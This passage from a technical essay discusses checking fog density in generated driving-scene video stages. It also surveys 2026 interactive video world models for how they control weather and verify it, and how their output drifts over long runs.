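The middle column shows that the measurement works. The last column has the stages in the right order, and a person or a classifier would call every picture foggy. But doubling the setting from 0.02 to 0.04 thickens the repainted fog by only about a sixth. If a network forgot little between those two stages, the likely reason would be that the fog had hardly changed.

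The designer should also measure the factors meant to stay constant, such as the number of cars and the brightness of the road, and confirm that the boards have not moved. A long run at one fixed setting would expose drift. If the test fails, the designer can plot results against the recovered densities, or repaint only the clear scene and add the fog afterwards, using the simulator's record of each pixel's distance. The second option restores the schedule as long as the repainting keeps the shapes in place.

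### Interactive world models

An interactive world model generates a video step by step and lets the user intervene along the way. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) defines it as a model that draws each new frame from a probability distribution that depends on the history so far and the latest controls. Such a model could in principle produce an endless street without 3D assets, but it could produce a controlled stream only if a researcher can set and verify the stream's factors.

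*MeteoVerse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that lets the user set rain, snow and fog separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1. When asked to add bad weather to a sunny scene, it produced the requested weather in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 29 per cent for five other models. It removed bad weather in 89 per cent of cases. If the fog stage of a stream were made this way, many clips would still lack proper fog, and the experimenter would not control how many. The scale also has no physical unit, because a vision-language model estimated the severity of the weather in the training videos. The paper shows the effect of changing the settings only in example pictures.

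Other papers mostly verify by category. *M4World* (2026), on a driving model, uses a vision-language model to answer questions such as whether a scene is sunny. *AutoAWG* (2026), on repainted driving videos, uses a classifier to check the weather and an object detector to check that the traffic is still there. *RealWeather* (2026) scores how real generated fog looks from 1 to 5. Tests like these could count all five levels of the dimming street as "daytime".

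Unscheduled change is another risk. *ABot-World-0* (2026) describes drift as a central problem because the model's own output becomes its next input, and *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) notes that things already shown can change once they leave the model's short-term context. Most of the interactive models compared in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) run for minutes, though the model it introduces runs for hours. For comparison, a single stage of the simulated street lasts 15 minutes.

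Continual learning research also studies world models as learners. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) tests whether world models for robot arms can reuse earlier skills without forgetting them. For generating streams, a mixed design looks more promising. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) reviews systems in which an engine or program keeps the state of the world and a video model only draws it. The engine can log every object and setting, so researchers can compare its records with the values recovered from the frames.
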